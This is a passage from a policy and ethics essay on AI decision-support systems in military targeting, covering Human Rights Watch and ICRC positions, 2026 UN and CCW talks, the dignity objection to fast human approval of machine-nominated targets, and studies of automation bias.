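- systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and their uses and effects are open to scrutiny.

The condition about cognitive capacities adds a limit on the scale of decision support, which the ICRC's recommendations lack. It restricts nominations to the number a person can understand, even if the software can produce more. An army could find that number with the same kind of test that would measure automation bias, by adding files until its analysts began to miss planted errors. Neither the coalition nor Human Rights Watch proposes a number or a test, so a government could claim that its system was already within its users' capacities, and outsiders would have little to check the claim against.

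An analyst may also be able to review forty files a day carefully but approve them all unread because she is bored or afraid of her superior. The demand for deliberative and informed decisions covers this case because it applies to how she actually decides as well as to what she is capable of.

The phrase "de facto automated" goes further than the ICRC has. It means that a machine may in effect have made a decision even though a person signed it. A clear example would be an officer approving 300 names without opening a file. Human Rights Watch does not conclude that the software in such a case has become an autonomous weapon. It left autonomous weapons out of the briefing and wants a separate treaty on them.

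### Reasons for stopping, and doubts about it

Human Rights Watch also supports a moratorium because armies field AI faster than anyone can test it. The duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm are based on the assumption that attackers can foresee how their tools will perform. Simulations and trials capture only part of a machine-learning system's behavior, and data from one war may not apply well to another. Withdrawing a faulty system later is not a sufficient safeguard, because by then an army has already tried it out on people.

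The British army signed a contract for a system called Asgard in January 2025 and used a prototype in a NATO exercise in Estonia only about four months later. The British presented it as a way to shorten the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and to double the army's lethality. Because an exercise is a sensible place to try a prototype, Asgard is better evidence of how much armies value speed than of careless testing.

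The argument about foresight may also be too broad. A commander cannot fully foresee how a human informant will perform either, and armies have always acted on informants' reports. The relevant test is how far she depends on the source and whether she can check it. Human Rights Watch makes a stronger argument when it describes a decision-maker who applies the law to "a representation of the situation" that she has no means of testing. An informant's handler can question him and compare his story with others, but an analyst cannot check an AI system's output if she cannot see what produced it and has no other evidence.

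The main practical problem with the moratorium is that the armies that most need restraining are the least likely to comply. Because Russia opposes any binding measure, the rules that would end a moratorium might never be agreed, so governments that joined would have to accept that it could be permanent. They would also find it hard to verify that others were complying, since it is much harder for inspectors to establish whether an intelligence unit's database ranks people than to count missiles. The demand for disclosure seems more attainable because it would not require anyone to give up a weapon or program. Disclosure would also help to settle whether over-reliance on AI killed civilians in Iran.

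In its briefing, Human Rights Watch lists dignity among the rights that states should consider when they develop and use military AI, along with life, privacy, non-discrimination and several others. It then refers to its earlier work on autonomous weapons and adds that many of those concerns apply to AI systems that are not autonomous weapons. In 2025 the organization had named dignity as one of two fundamental principles that autonomous weapons would undermine. Together, these statements come close to applying the dignity objection to decision support. But the "many" concerns may not include dignity, and the briefing goes on to discuss privacy and discrimination without explaining how approving a target nominated by a machine would violate anyone's dignity.

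### Human rights as ethics or as law

Joris and colleagues, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, complained that most delegations in Geneva affirmed that human rights law applies to military AI but made little use of it. They said speakers in the official sessions mostly treated human rights obligations as ethical considerations rather than binding law.

An army that treats privacy as an ethical consideration can think about it and still take a whole city's phone records to train a system to recognize fighters. If privacy is a legal right, the army needs a legal basis and must show that collecting the records is necessary and proportionate, and people whose records it took may also have a claim to a remedy. Joris and colleagues object that delegates treated such datasets as neutral technical inputs. They argue that registering people's biometric data and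 then using it to fill target lists engages the rights to privacy and non-discrimination whether or not the army uses the resulting system in war.

They partly blame the setting. A disarmament office convened the talks, and most of the invited speakers were specialists in humanitarian law. Representatives of the UN human rights office argued that human rights law was relevant, but they did so at side events. Companies also received little attention in the official sessions, although they supply the models, computing and much of the technical expertise.

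Joris and colleagues want states to build on their existing general rules for AI. They cite General Assembly resolution 78/265 of 2024, which calls on states to refrain from using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. They also cite the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention whose principles include human dignity. These precedents are weaker than they appear, because the resolution expressly concerns non-military AI, the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the convention excludes national defence. A defence ministry's lawyer could cite all three as evidence that states meant to treat military AI separately. General human rights treaties are a better basis for the complaint, because they continue to apply in war and have no exemption for armies.

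If states accepted the complaint, it would probably strengthen the legal protection of privacy more than that of dignity. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has an article on privacy but none that gives everyone a separate right to dignity. A family's lawyer who claimed that an army violated a man's dignity by approving his death in a few seconds would still need an argument like Heyns's about what a target is owed. Delegates who called that argument ethics rather than law would have a point, at least outside the countries and regions that recognize dignity as a right of its own.

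### What states decided in the autumn

In October the subject returned to the General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, Pakistan pointed out that armies already use AI to identify targets and warned that without human control the technology could worsen already difficult problems. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement also insisted on human control. The United States considered the UN the wrong place to debate "superintelligence" in the military domain.

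That month Robin Geiss, director of the UN's independent disarmament research institute, told journalists that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making". According to FinanzNachrichten's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, he said that AI shortens the time between identifying a target and striking it, and lets forces engage an unprecedented number of targets each day. His institute was about to launch a forum that would, among other things, try to agree on what terms such as "autonomy" mean. This could be useful, because much of the disagreement about machine-nominated targets is about what counts as a human decision.

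On 30 October the First Committee adopted its third annual resolution on military AI, led by South Korea and the Netherlands. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that 171 states supported it and that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. Committee resolutions still go to the full Assembly for a final vote. The dialogue would keep decision support on the UN's agenda, as many participants at Geneva had wanted, but it is not a negotiation, and the vote does not impose a moratorium. Human Rights Watch had criticized earlier international declarations for their abstract language of "responsibility", which it thought could obscure states' existing duties.

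The committee dealt with autonomous weapons in a separate resolution, which 163 states supported, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC described this resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The forum for negotiating it was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties began a five-day review conference in Geneva in mid-November.

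The conference had a better starting point than earlier meetings because its group of government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. By the mid-point of the conference, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

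The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a large majority was not enough. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed approach. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) reports that these three objected mainly to a binding result. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia in particular.

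Early on 21 November the parties agreed on a compromise. Over two years, a group of government experts will develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A binding protocol remains possible. ABC Color described this as the opening of formal negotiations, whereas Khaama Press reported that states had failed to launch formal negotiations on a treaty. Both descriptions are understandable, because the experts will draft a text but nobody has promised it will be binding.

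Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. In its statement, quoted by ABC Color, it argued that the matter had become more urgent during 2026 because AI systems had shown that they might act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. This concern about machines that act by themselves applies less to a program that produces a list for an officer to review, unless the officer approves whatever is on it.

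Even a binding protocol would probably not cover AI-DSS, since the mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons. The United States could accept such a protocol and keep using Maven as it did in Iran, provided that a person approved each strike. The title of the ICRC president's speech to the Security Council on 24 November was broader, stating that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). "Technology" and "method" can include software that only advises. Governments that want rules for such software can discuss them again in April 2027, at a summit in Nairobi on responsible military AI.

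## Whether the dignity objection holds when a person approves the strike

Suppose an AI-DSS correctly nominates a man as the leader of a mortar team. IHL allows the army to kill him, and he is alone in a farm building with no civilians nearby. In one version, an officer looks at his score and photograph and approves the strike after 20 seconds. In the other, she spends two hours reading his intercepted calls, watching a drone feed and considering whether his death would achieve anything, then approves the same strike. In both versions, nobody else in the army has considered his case.

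The example leaves out mistakes and civilian deaths because both already give lawyers good reasons to object to hasty approval. If the fighter could object to the 20-second approval but not to the two-hour one, his objection has to come from something like dignity.

### Three things dignity might require

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, finds two claims in the literature on dignity and autonomous weapons. The "status" claim is that nobody may reduce a person to an object of instrumental calculation. The "agency" claim is that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. With an autonomous weapon there is little need to divide the agency claim further. But an officer can be accountable for a death she never thought about, so once a person approves the strike there are three possible requirements:

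- a person must make the decision to attack (the decision requirement);
- a person must deliberate about this particular target (the deliberation requirement);
- an army must not kill anyone on the strength of a data profile (the no-profile requirement).

Both versions of the strike meet the decision requirement, because the officer could have refused and will have to answer for the death. Only the two-hour approval meets the deliberation requirement. The two hours matter only as evidence that she deliberated.

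Drinkall uses "meaningful human deliberation" to mean an operator's capacity to assess a system's proposals critically, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits. He devised the term for commanders choosing between plans drafted by a language model, not specifically for decisions to kill a particular person. It also requires only that the operator have this capacity. An officer who has two hours to review a strike but approves it after 20 seconds has the capacity but does not use it, so the targeted fighter does not benefit from it.

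The 20-second approval fails the no-profile requirement because the officer had almost nothing except the score. The two-hour approval may pass, depending on what she found. If the drone feed showed the man aiming a mortar, it passes, because the profile only brought him to her attention. But if she reviewed only the calls and movements the system used to compute his score, she merely checked its work, and he still dies because he resembles other fighters. On the strictest reading of the requirement, no review would be enough, because she would never have opened his file without the profile.

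### Where the official texts fit

The table sorts the main texts by these requirements. "Word only" means a body mentions dignity in connection with decision support but bases no argument on it.

| Text | Wording | Requirement | Extended to AI-DSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns, 2017 | A human being considers whether force is necessary | Deliberation | No |
| ICRC ethics report, 2018 | Human agency and intention | Decision | No |
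| ICRC position on autonomous weapons, 2021 | "Effective human deliberation" | Deliberation | No |
| Human Rights Committee, 2018 | "Compassion and judgment" | Too general | No |
| Human Rights Council draft resolution, 2022 | Human decision-making, linked to dignity | Decision | Broad enough to include it, but gives no argument |
| African Commission, 2021 | Meaningful human control, with dignity in a list of principles | Too general | Word only |
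| Five special rapporteurs on Gaza, 2024 | "Lowered human due diligence" | None, as they did not mention dignity | No |
| ICRC recommendations, 2025 | Control and judgment where "life, liberty, and dignity" are at risk | Too general | Word only |
| Advisory Committee, 2025 | Algorithms that classify and target people reduce life to data | No-profile | Yes, on its wording |

Of the official bodies, the Advisory Committee comes closest to expressly extending the dignity objection to strikes that a person approves, though it does not argue for doing so. Its complaint that algorithms weaken moral judgment also relates to deliberation.

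The ICRC's recommendation is hard to place because the ICRC calls for human judgment, which sounds like deliberation, but treats dignity as something a decision might damage. The UN's advisory body on AI had been even vaguer in 2024, when it listed AI-assisted targeting among many risks to dignity, including nudging.

The ICRC's working method may be part of the reason. It describes its work on weapons as "effects-based", meaning it assesses what a weapon or method does, or foreseeably will do, to civilians and combatants. The two approvals of the mortar leader have the same effects. The ICRC also raises concerns about weapons and methods that pose ethical challenges, so it could still object to the 20-second version, but it could not cite a difference in harm.

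The August 2026 joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president does not extend the objection to strikes that a person approves either. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they warned about "AI-enabled" as well as autonomous weapons. The wider term could cover a missile with AI guidance, but a program that gives an officer a list of names is not a weapon in the ordinary sense.

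### Those who make the extension openly

Campaigners have been much more direct. In *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza*, Stop Killer Robots accepts that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon and that a human separately decides on each strike. It still argues that Lavender shows two of the main problems with autonomous weapons, a loss of meaningful human control and "digital dehumanisation", which means reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions that harm them. It says that ranking Gaza's population by behavioural profiles with a 10% margin of error reduces human beings to data points and raises grave concerns about the violation of their dignity.

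Citing the margin of error confuses the dignity objection. If ranking people as potential targets is degrading, a perfect ranking would be degrading too. If the errors are the problem, a more accurate program would solve it, and the mortar leader, whom the system identified correctly, has no complaint.

"Digital dehumanisation" is also a broad term. A bank that refuses someone a loan because of a credit score has reduced him to data and harmed him, but few people would call this a violation of his dignity. Killing is far worse, but an objection based on that difference depends largely on the severity of the harm rather than the use of data. People also killed one another on thin evidence long before that evidence was digital. Campaigners sometimes include the loss of dignity in the definition itself. The term then can't be used to argue that Lavender violates dignity, because anyone who applies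 it to Lavender has already assumed so.

The digital rights group Access Now deals with accuracy better. Its *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence* argues that reducing people to data points has grave consequences for their dignity, safety and lives, both when a system malfunctions and when it works as intended. It concludes that there is no ethical way to use Lavender and that governments must ban systems that generate targets. This is the no-profile requirement in its strictest form, and it would also rule out the two-hour approval. But much of Access Now's evidence about systems that work as intended concerns mass killing, including pressure on soldiers to produce more targets every day and the use of unguided bombs on people's homes, and none of this happened at the farm building.

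Civilian law offers some support for objecting to the profiles themselves. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) treats comprehensive personality profiles, or "super scores" that imply total surveillance, as a possible sign that a system violates dignity. It adds that nobody had yet worked out how to turn dignity into a usable test of risk. Lavender's ratings look a lot like super scores. On this account, however, the army wrongs a shopkeeper as much as a fighter, and it does so by computing the score, before any officer opens a file. The complaint is serious, but it is probably easier to make about privacy, and it doesn't depend on whether the officer spends 20 seconds or two hours on the file.

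Adrián Agenjo, writing for Opinio Juris about Lavender, argued that such systems violate dignity because they depersonalize people by turning them into statistics and deprive them of a right to have their fate determined through human deliberation. He based the first point on the principle that nobody may treat humans as objects or means, which he illustrated with the ban on human shields. That example doesn't fit the mortar leader very well, because someone who hides behind a civilian uses that civilian as a tool, whereas the army wants to stop the mortar leader from firing, not to use him.

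Life sentences with no prospect of release illustrate his second point better. Courts have found that these sentences violate dignity because they judge a person in advance and leave no room for change. A 20-second approval also leaves very little time for anyone to change their mind. The comparison is imperfect because a prisoner is in custody and has years to change, while the fighter may be about to fire.

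Some scholars of humanitarian law start instead from the principle of humanity, which underlies that law and restrains violence to protect life and dignity. They argue that AI decision-support systems can dehumanize targets by treating them as data, and can undermine the dignity of the people who review the output. Dignity in this sense includes making moral choices and taking responsibility for them, which an officer who only ticks boxes has little chance to do.

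The argument about the reviewer holds up well in the example. In the 20-second version, the army makes the officer answer for a death without giving her a proper chance to decide on it. This gives her, but not the fighter, a reason to complain.

The principle of humanity offers the fighter less protection. Lawyers disagree about whether it is more than a guide to interpreting other rules, and they have invoked it mostly to oppose unnecessary suffering and to support humane treatment of civilians and people who can no longer fight. The fighter belongs to neither group, and he suffers no more from the missile if a person reviews the strike for 20 seconds than for two hours. The scholars who make the dignity argument also accept that AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) could protect civilians. They propose non-binding principles, including designing the systems with safeguards for dignity,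 and do not ask for a ban.

Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, reaches a similar conclusion about rapid approval without relying on dignity. The title refers to Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar thinks this refusal suggests that human authorization is the main safeguard, but she argues that authorization is not the same as judgment. A system that only displays information leaves the officer free to work out who is a lawful target, whereas one that generates target profiles has already selected the features that count and gives the officer a result without the context needed to assess it.

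Villar's distinction between displaying and nominating is useful, but she claims too much when she says that nominations prevent officers from making the legal assessment. The two-hour officer received a nomination and then found the context herself. Villar's argument therefore supports a duty to deliberate, but it supports the no-profile requirement only where the army doesn't let the officer see anything beyond the profile.

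### The argument and its objections

The best version of the extension drops the broad claim about data and keeps Heyns's central point:

1. A target is owed a human being who considers whether killing him is necessary.
2. An officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds, on the strength of a score, does not consider this.
3. Nobody else in the process has considered it either.

The army therefore wrongs the target in the same way as it would by using an autonomous weapon. The officer's presence makes no difference because she did not do what her presence was supposed to ensure.

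One answer is that the original objection was to strikes that no human could refuse. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* observes that most of the literature on dignity condemns autonomous weapons used without meaningful human control. It quotes Asaro's objection to "an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Human Rights Watch, as quoted in ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), similarly objected to "killer robots" making life-or-death decisions. Tech Policy Press' *When algorithms decide who is a target* raises such objections in discussing the Israeli army's AI, although a person approved the targets in that case.

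This answer works for the two-hour officer. Heyns accepted that machines are permissible where humans are "the real decision makers" and somebody can be held accountable, and she is plainly a real decision maker. It does not work for the 20-second officer, given what could have led her to refuse. She might have rejected a low score or a photograph of a child, but she had seen nothing from which she could judge whether killing this man was necessary. B., the Israeli officer who checked only that targets were men, could also refuse, but his check had nothing to do with necessity.

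The dignity objection still extends to approved strikes when a commander has set the targeting criteria in advance, but only if the approvals are as cursory as the 20-second one. An army might reply that the commander had already done the thinking when she decided that mortar leaders had to die because their fire was killing her soldiers, and set the score above which the system would nominate people. Heyns noted that IHL allows commanders to target categories of people by status or conduct, and he did not require a fresh decision before every shot. But he also explained that a weapon that uses facial recognition might not be fully autonomous, because the person who enters a face has already chosen that individual. A commander who sets a threshold for a population of two million hasn't chosen any individual. She doesn't know who will be on the list or where they will be, so she is much further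 from the individual than a gunner who shells a known trench.

A second objection is that commanders have long approved targets, often quickly and while tired, from files that other people compiled. If approving a strike quickly wrongs the fighter when software compiled the file, it should also wrong him when a sergeant did.

However, the objection should compare the two whole procedures, not only the two signatures. To compile the file, the sergeant had to read the man's calls, compare them with other reports and decide that the man was worth attacking. Heyns asked for human deliberation somewhere in the process. If the sergeant had considered whether the man needed to die, the man would have received the deliberation he was owed, even if the commander signed after 20 seconds.

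This reply creates two problems for critics of AI-DSS. An army could meet the deliberation requirement by having someone consider each person at an earlier stage, then make the final approval as fast as it liked. The reply also gives no reason to single out software. In the American drone campaigns of the 2000s and 2010s, "signature strikes" killed unidentified people because their behaviour fitted a pattern. If nobody considered those people as individuals either, the dignity objection applies equally to their deaths.

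The history of targeting counts more heavily against the no-profile requirement. A soldier who shoots an enemy in uniform at 300 metres knows only that the target matches a description. IHL permits this, and wars would be hard to fight if it did not. Anyone who accepts ordinary warfare therefore cannot hold that killing someone because he fits a profile always violates his dignity.

A narrower objection might hold, that an army should not kill anyone merely because he resembles people it is allowed to kill. The enemy soldier's uniform is evidence about him because he put it on, whereas a high score may show only that a man's calls and movements resemble those of fighters. The 20-second approval would fail this test, and the two-hour approval would pass if the officer saw the man with the mortar. But the two kinds of evidence can overlap, since frequent calls to a known commander are a man's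 own acts and also make him resemble fighters. None of the official texts draws this distinction, and in practice it would probably amount to a demand for better evidence.

Another objection is that better information may spare civilians, as the ICRC grants. In its April 2025 submission, the ICRC repeated its advice that armies use open online sources to find out where civilians are in a city, and said AI could help collect and synthesize these sources. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that precise modern weapons might reduce violations of dignity in war, because imprecise ones have left people to die slowly and in agony. If AI-DSS help an army kill fewer people, and less cruelly, rejecting them in the name of dignity seems perverse.

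This objection largely succeeds against a ban on all targeting software, but it mostly fails against the deliberation requirement because the officer can use the same software and still deliberate for two hours.

Deliberating before a strike can sometimes endanger other people. If a mortar team is about to shell a market, the people there could reasonably object to spending two hours considering the dignity of the team's commander. The requirement to deliberate therefore can't be absolute, but it could still be a strong presumption that gives way when delay would lead to deaths. An army that spends 20 seconds approving each target cannot use that exception to justify most of its approvals.

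The most difficult objection is that if rapid approval is wrong because it causes errors, dignity adds nothing to the case against it. Critics of Lavender nearly always cite its mistakes, and the law on precautions already covers careless verification. The example of the mortar leader shows how much of the unease about rapid approval comes from errors. Many readers will probably be much less troubled by the 20-second strike once they learn that the system was right and nobody else was hurt.

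Recklessness can explain some of the unease without appealing to dignity. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still behaved badly because of what might have happened. The officer who approved the strike in 20 seconds was reckless in the same way, since she would have approved a strike on an innocent man with the same score. Her conduct was wrong because it put civilians at risk, but that doesn't show that she wronged the fighter.

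Dignity is supposed to provide a reason for human review that doesn't depend on reducing errors. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* similarly objects that arguments from civilian harm imply that attacking combatants with autonomous weapons is acceptable as long as civilians are unharmed. This would matter in practice if reviewers came to introduce more errors than they removed, because dignity would still be a reason to keep them. So the objection that dignity adds nothing is wrong, at least if premise 1 is true.

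Premise 1 is less clearly true for a lawful target in war. The officer who took two hours also killed the fighter. If she would have approved every lawful target regardless of what she read, it's hard to see what he gained from her deliberation. He gained something only if she might have decided to let him live, for instance because the front had moved and his mortar no longer mattered. IHL does not generally require her to consider this. A defender of the dignity objection has to say that the fighter is owed a real chance of restraint that the law does not give him. Heyns believed this, and his example of the German pilot who spared an American bomber shows why the view is attractive. A government that thinks IHL already strikes the right balance between military needs and humanity has no particular reason to agree.

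A violation of dignity would also be hard to prove. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) considers drones that can operate either autonomously or under remote control. An outside observer could not tell which mode a drone was in when it killed a man, and so could not know whether his dignity had been violated. The mortar leader's family would be in much the same position, because the crater would look the same whether a person took 20 seconds or two hours to approve the strike.

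The fighter may have been wronged even if nobody ever discovers it, but the objection is of little practical use without records of the review. Even complete records would not show whether the officer was ever willing to reject a lawful target. Her past rejections would be better evidence, if they included some men the system had identified correctly.

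## Testing the requirements against a twenty-second approval

Suppose an AI-DSS lists men it rates as likely members of an armed group, and one reviewer works through the list. For each man, she sees a name and a score, listens to a recording from his phone to confirm that he is male, and approves or rejects him within 20 seconds. Nobody investigated the men before the software listed them, and nobody will check their identities after her review. Another team later estimates how many civilians each strike would kill, so she decides only whether each man is a lawful target.

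This is a model based mostly on the account of B., the Israeli officer who described his work to Abraham, and not a finding about Israel's army. The IDF disputes B.'s account. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also think early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they put more weight on the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the commanders who set that threshold matter more than the reviewer. The model is still useful for testing the requirements, because a requirement that cannot rule out a process with so little review will rule out few others.

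### The requirements, one by one

The table below applies the main requirements to the model. It includes one text not discussed above, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. They agreed that states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, partly to reduce automation bias.

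| Requirement | Who states it | Does the model process breach it? | Record that would prove the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Yes, unless urgency prevented further checks | Intelligence that the army held and she never opened; the time between approval and strike |
| In case of doubt, treat the person as a civilian | Additional Protocol I, Article 50(1) | Yes, wherever the score leaves real doubt | The score, and the error rate that commanders knew about |
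| Do not use the output as the sole basis for a legal assessment | ICRC | Arguably not, because she also heard a voice | A log of the sources she opened |
| Cross-check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence | ICRC | Yes, if there was any | The same log, next to a list of what the army held on the man |
| Do not let the software impair or displace human judgment | ICRC | Yes | Her instructions and her approval rate |
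| Consider slowing down | ICRC | Not if somebody considered it | Minutes of the discussion |
| Train users in the system's limits | ICRC; Political Declaration | Impossible to tell from the process | Training records |
| Keep speed and scale within users' cognitive capacities | Human Rights Watch; Stop Killer Robots | Probably | Trials that show the pace at which reviewers begin to miss errors |
| Do not use AI as the primary basis for a decision to kill | Guyot and Moyes | Yes | A file in which the score is the only evidence of membership |
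| Examine each target independently | The IDF's own directives | Yes | The directive and the computer logs |
| Keep machine selection of human targets under meaningful human control | African Commission | Probably, though it does not define the term | Her approval rate, and her reasons for any rejections |
| Have a person consider whether killing this man is necessary | Heyns, for autonomous weapons | Yes, if the argument extends to approved strikes | Records of every earlier stage, and even these might not settle it |

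The process breaches most of the requirements, mostly because no team had properly investigated each man beforehand. If one had, nearly every "yes" in the table would become a "no", even at 20 seconds per man. Giving her 20 minutes for each man but no further evidence would change almost none of the answers.

Human Rights Watch writes that a decision-maker needs "training, information, time, and procedures" to exercise judgment. The model reviewer lacks information and time, and her procedure stops her from getting more of either.

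The team that estimates civilian harm cannot correct flaws earlier in the process. Some legal scholars treat proportionality as a last safeguard, which matters only once the attacker has taken every feasible precaution and some civilian harm remains unavoidable. More simply, the team takes the reviewer's answer as given. If she has mistakenly approved a baker as a target, they will count his death as a military gain and leave him out of the civilian total.

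### How much time review takes

The officers' figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a slower review would have taken. The last column assumes 50 reviewers each working eight hours a day.

| Time per nomination | Work for 37,000 nominations | Duration with 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | half a day |
| 10 minutes | about 6,170 hours | about 15 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | about 93 days |

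These inputs are uncertain because 37,000 was a peak and only B. reported the 20 seconds. Human Rights Watch, relying on the same investigation, refers only to "tens of thousands" of nominations. Being on the list did not mean being bombed, so these figures don't measure strikes or deaths.

If the 10% error rate that the officers reported held for the whole list, it would contain 3,700 wrong names. Checking for a male voice removes only the women among them. If half of the wrong names belonged to women, the check would leave 1,850 wrong names among 35,150, an error rate of about 5%. If only a tenth did, the check would leave 3,330 among 36,630, or about 9%. B. said most of the mistakes involved other males, so the higher rate is probably closer to the truth.

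If ten-minute reviews caught 1,850 wrong names that the quick check would have missed, the extra time would be about 5,960 hours, or a little over three hours for each person wrongly listed. The 1,850 is a guess, and it depends on the reviewer having something to find in those ten minutes. But even if the time per person were ten times higher, it would be about four working days, which seems a small amount of work.

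A high tempo alone does not prove that approvals were rushed. The campaign against Iran reportedly opened with 1,000 targets in a day. At that pace, one approver working round the clock would have had 86 seconds per target, but 50 approvers on duty at all times would have had 72 minutes per target. With a total staff of 50, each working one eight-hour shift, the time would have been 24 minutes per target.

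There may not be many reviewers. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, needed only 20 people to match an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 support staff. On a day with 1,000 targets, 2,000 people on duty would have 48 hours of staff time per target. Twenty people would have about 29 minutes per target for all their work, including the review. Maven does much of the work the other staff used to do, and the comparison does not show how many people reviewed targets in Iran. But it suggests that armies may use such software partly to reduce staff, which leaves fewer people to notice when the software is wrong.

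### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

The case for slower review assumes that people with more time or better information would catch more errors. The closest military evidence comes from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five untimed practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which they saw each picture for 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

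People's willingness to switch after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Participants also switched more often in harder rounds, but difficulty covered both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so this result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

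In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the group from the earlier sample.

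These percentages understate the risk because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. A reviewer who did as well as the cadets would still be misled by about one in twelve pieces of bad advice, even with the evidence in front of her.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful because they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials almost exactly matches a count that includes every easy round with AI advice. If those rounds were included, participants who were right from the start would appear to have rejected the advice. Still, rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following wrong advice. The researchers cite the USS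 Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode the ship's computer, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not show that military training made the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey. Those who did knew more about AI than the public sample and took the test three years later. They also got 77% right during practice, against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences and accept that they cannot prove the cause. If reliance on AI peaks among people who know a little about it, as it does on Horowitz and Kahn's curve, a one-day course could leave reviewers more trusting of AI than before.

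Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen nine correct nominations in a row may well be less alert to the tenth.

Two features of the aircraft task probably helped people perform better than the model reviewer would. Participants could compare the picture with a guide, but she has nothing that shows whether a man is a fighter. They also gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas she sees the machine's recommendation first and may anchor on it. The order may matter less than expected. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's recommendation came before their own decision.

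Evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants relied significantly more on the AI when they were short of time, which seemed to worsen the effects of automation bias. But time pressure also appeared to hurt their performance less when they had the AI's help than when they worked alone, and automation bias did not appear to be the main bias. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes a study by Cao and colleagues in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. That may be sensible when the AI is usually right, but it means an army cannot assume that longer reviews will produce more rejections.

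The effort needed to reject a recommendation also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. An army that asks for one click to approve a man as a target but a written explanation to reject him would build the same effect into its targeting.

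The evidence best supports the ICRC's recommendation 5, on testing how people use a system. The size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so an army cannot assume that a figure from an experiment on aircraft applies to its own system. Recommendation 13, on cross-checking, also has good support. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs pushed users to verify the output independently. The same research gives only partial support to recommendation 2, on transparent interfaces, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The evidence for recommendation 12, on training, is suggestive.

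Tactical patience, under recommendation 15, has the weakest support if it means only delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among possible remedies, but delay is more likely to help if the reviewer can use the time to open another source.

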